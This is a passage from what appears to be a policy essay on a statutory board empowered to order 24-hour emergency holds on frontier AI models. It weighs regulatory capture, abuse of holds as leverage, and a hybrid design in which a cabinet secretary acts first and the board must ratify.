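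The official who holds the shutdown power might use it too readily, since people will blame her for a disaster but soon forget a day's interruption. Limiting each hold to 24 hours makes this tolerable. At $2 million an hour, five mistaken one-day holds in a year would cost $240 million, about a quarter of the cost of one mistaken 19-day shutdown.

Capture, when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is a particular danger in AI because so many experts work for the developers or hope to. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes recruiting members from the government's testing center and from independent organizations such as METR and Redwood Research. That is a small pool, and METR has done evaluations for OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary AI researchers may know too little about catastrophic risk, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey that Hastings-Woodhouse cites had not heard of basic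 concepts in the field. To limit capture, Congress could forbid members to own shares in AI companies, or to work for one for several years after leaving.

A secretary is open to the same influence, and it is harder to see. Commerce ended the June order through private talks in which Anthropic promised computing power and early access. To win over a board, a company has to persuade three people, who then have to publish their reasons.

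### Abuse by the board

Board members can also misuse an emergency. The Fed's governors took most of AIG in return for a loan, and the SEC later regretted its hasty ban on short selling.

This board's design has a loophole. When one hold expires, the next duty member could order another on the same facts, so five members could keep a model offline for five days without a vote. Governor Whitmer's second COVID-19 declaration likewise extended an expiring emergency on the same facts. The statute should therefore allow only one single-member hold on the same facts.

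The law should also prevent the board from using a hold as leverage. The conditions for lifting a hold should concern only the danger that caused it. If the board wants a developer to share computing power or submit future models for testing, it should ask through its ordinary procedure, while the model is running. These limits work only if a court can hear the developer within days, which neither bill guarantees.

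### Letting the executive act first

A hybrid would let a cabinet secretary issue the first order, which would lapse unless the board ratified it. The secretary can draw on the intelligence agencies and enforce the order, while the board decides whether the emergency continues. In the earlier comparison of costs, the harm from a wrongful order outweighed the benefit of acting quickly after about 25 hours, so 24 hours is a reasonable limit here too. The later stages could follow the board's own design.

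Under the hybrid, Commerce could have stopped Fable 5 just as quickly on June 12. Lutnick would then have needed three votes by 5:21 p.m. on Saturday, which is demanding but realistic, judging by the Sunday votes on Silicon Valley Bank.

The hybrid gives the president a reason to keep enough board seats filled, because every emergency order from his own secretary expires within a day unless three members vote to extend it. He may fill the seats with loyalists, but the Senate can question them first, and they have to put their names to each extension.

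Ratification can become a formality, as the Fed's vote on the first Bear Stearns loan may have been. A board can reverse a shutdown more easily than a rescue, because a safe model can be back online within about a day. But a member who votes to restart a model will be blamed if it then does harm, so members will tend to approve the first extension. The seven-day vote is likely to be a better check, because members will have heard from the company by then.

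A secretary who is friendly with a developer might never issue the first order. The statute should therefore let either the secretary or the duty member start a hold, and require the board's votes to continue it. The duty member will usually act first on a test inside a company, if incident reports go to the board, while the secretary will probably act first on an attack from abroad.

The hybrid also fails if the secretary can use another law when he loses the vote. If the board refused on Saturday, Commerce could send an export-control letter on Monday. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's stated reason in June was that foreign military intelligence might get the models, and he could claim that this is a different risk. To stop him, the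 statute would have to bar any order that keeps the same model offline on the same facts, whatever reason the secretary gives.
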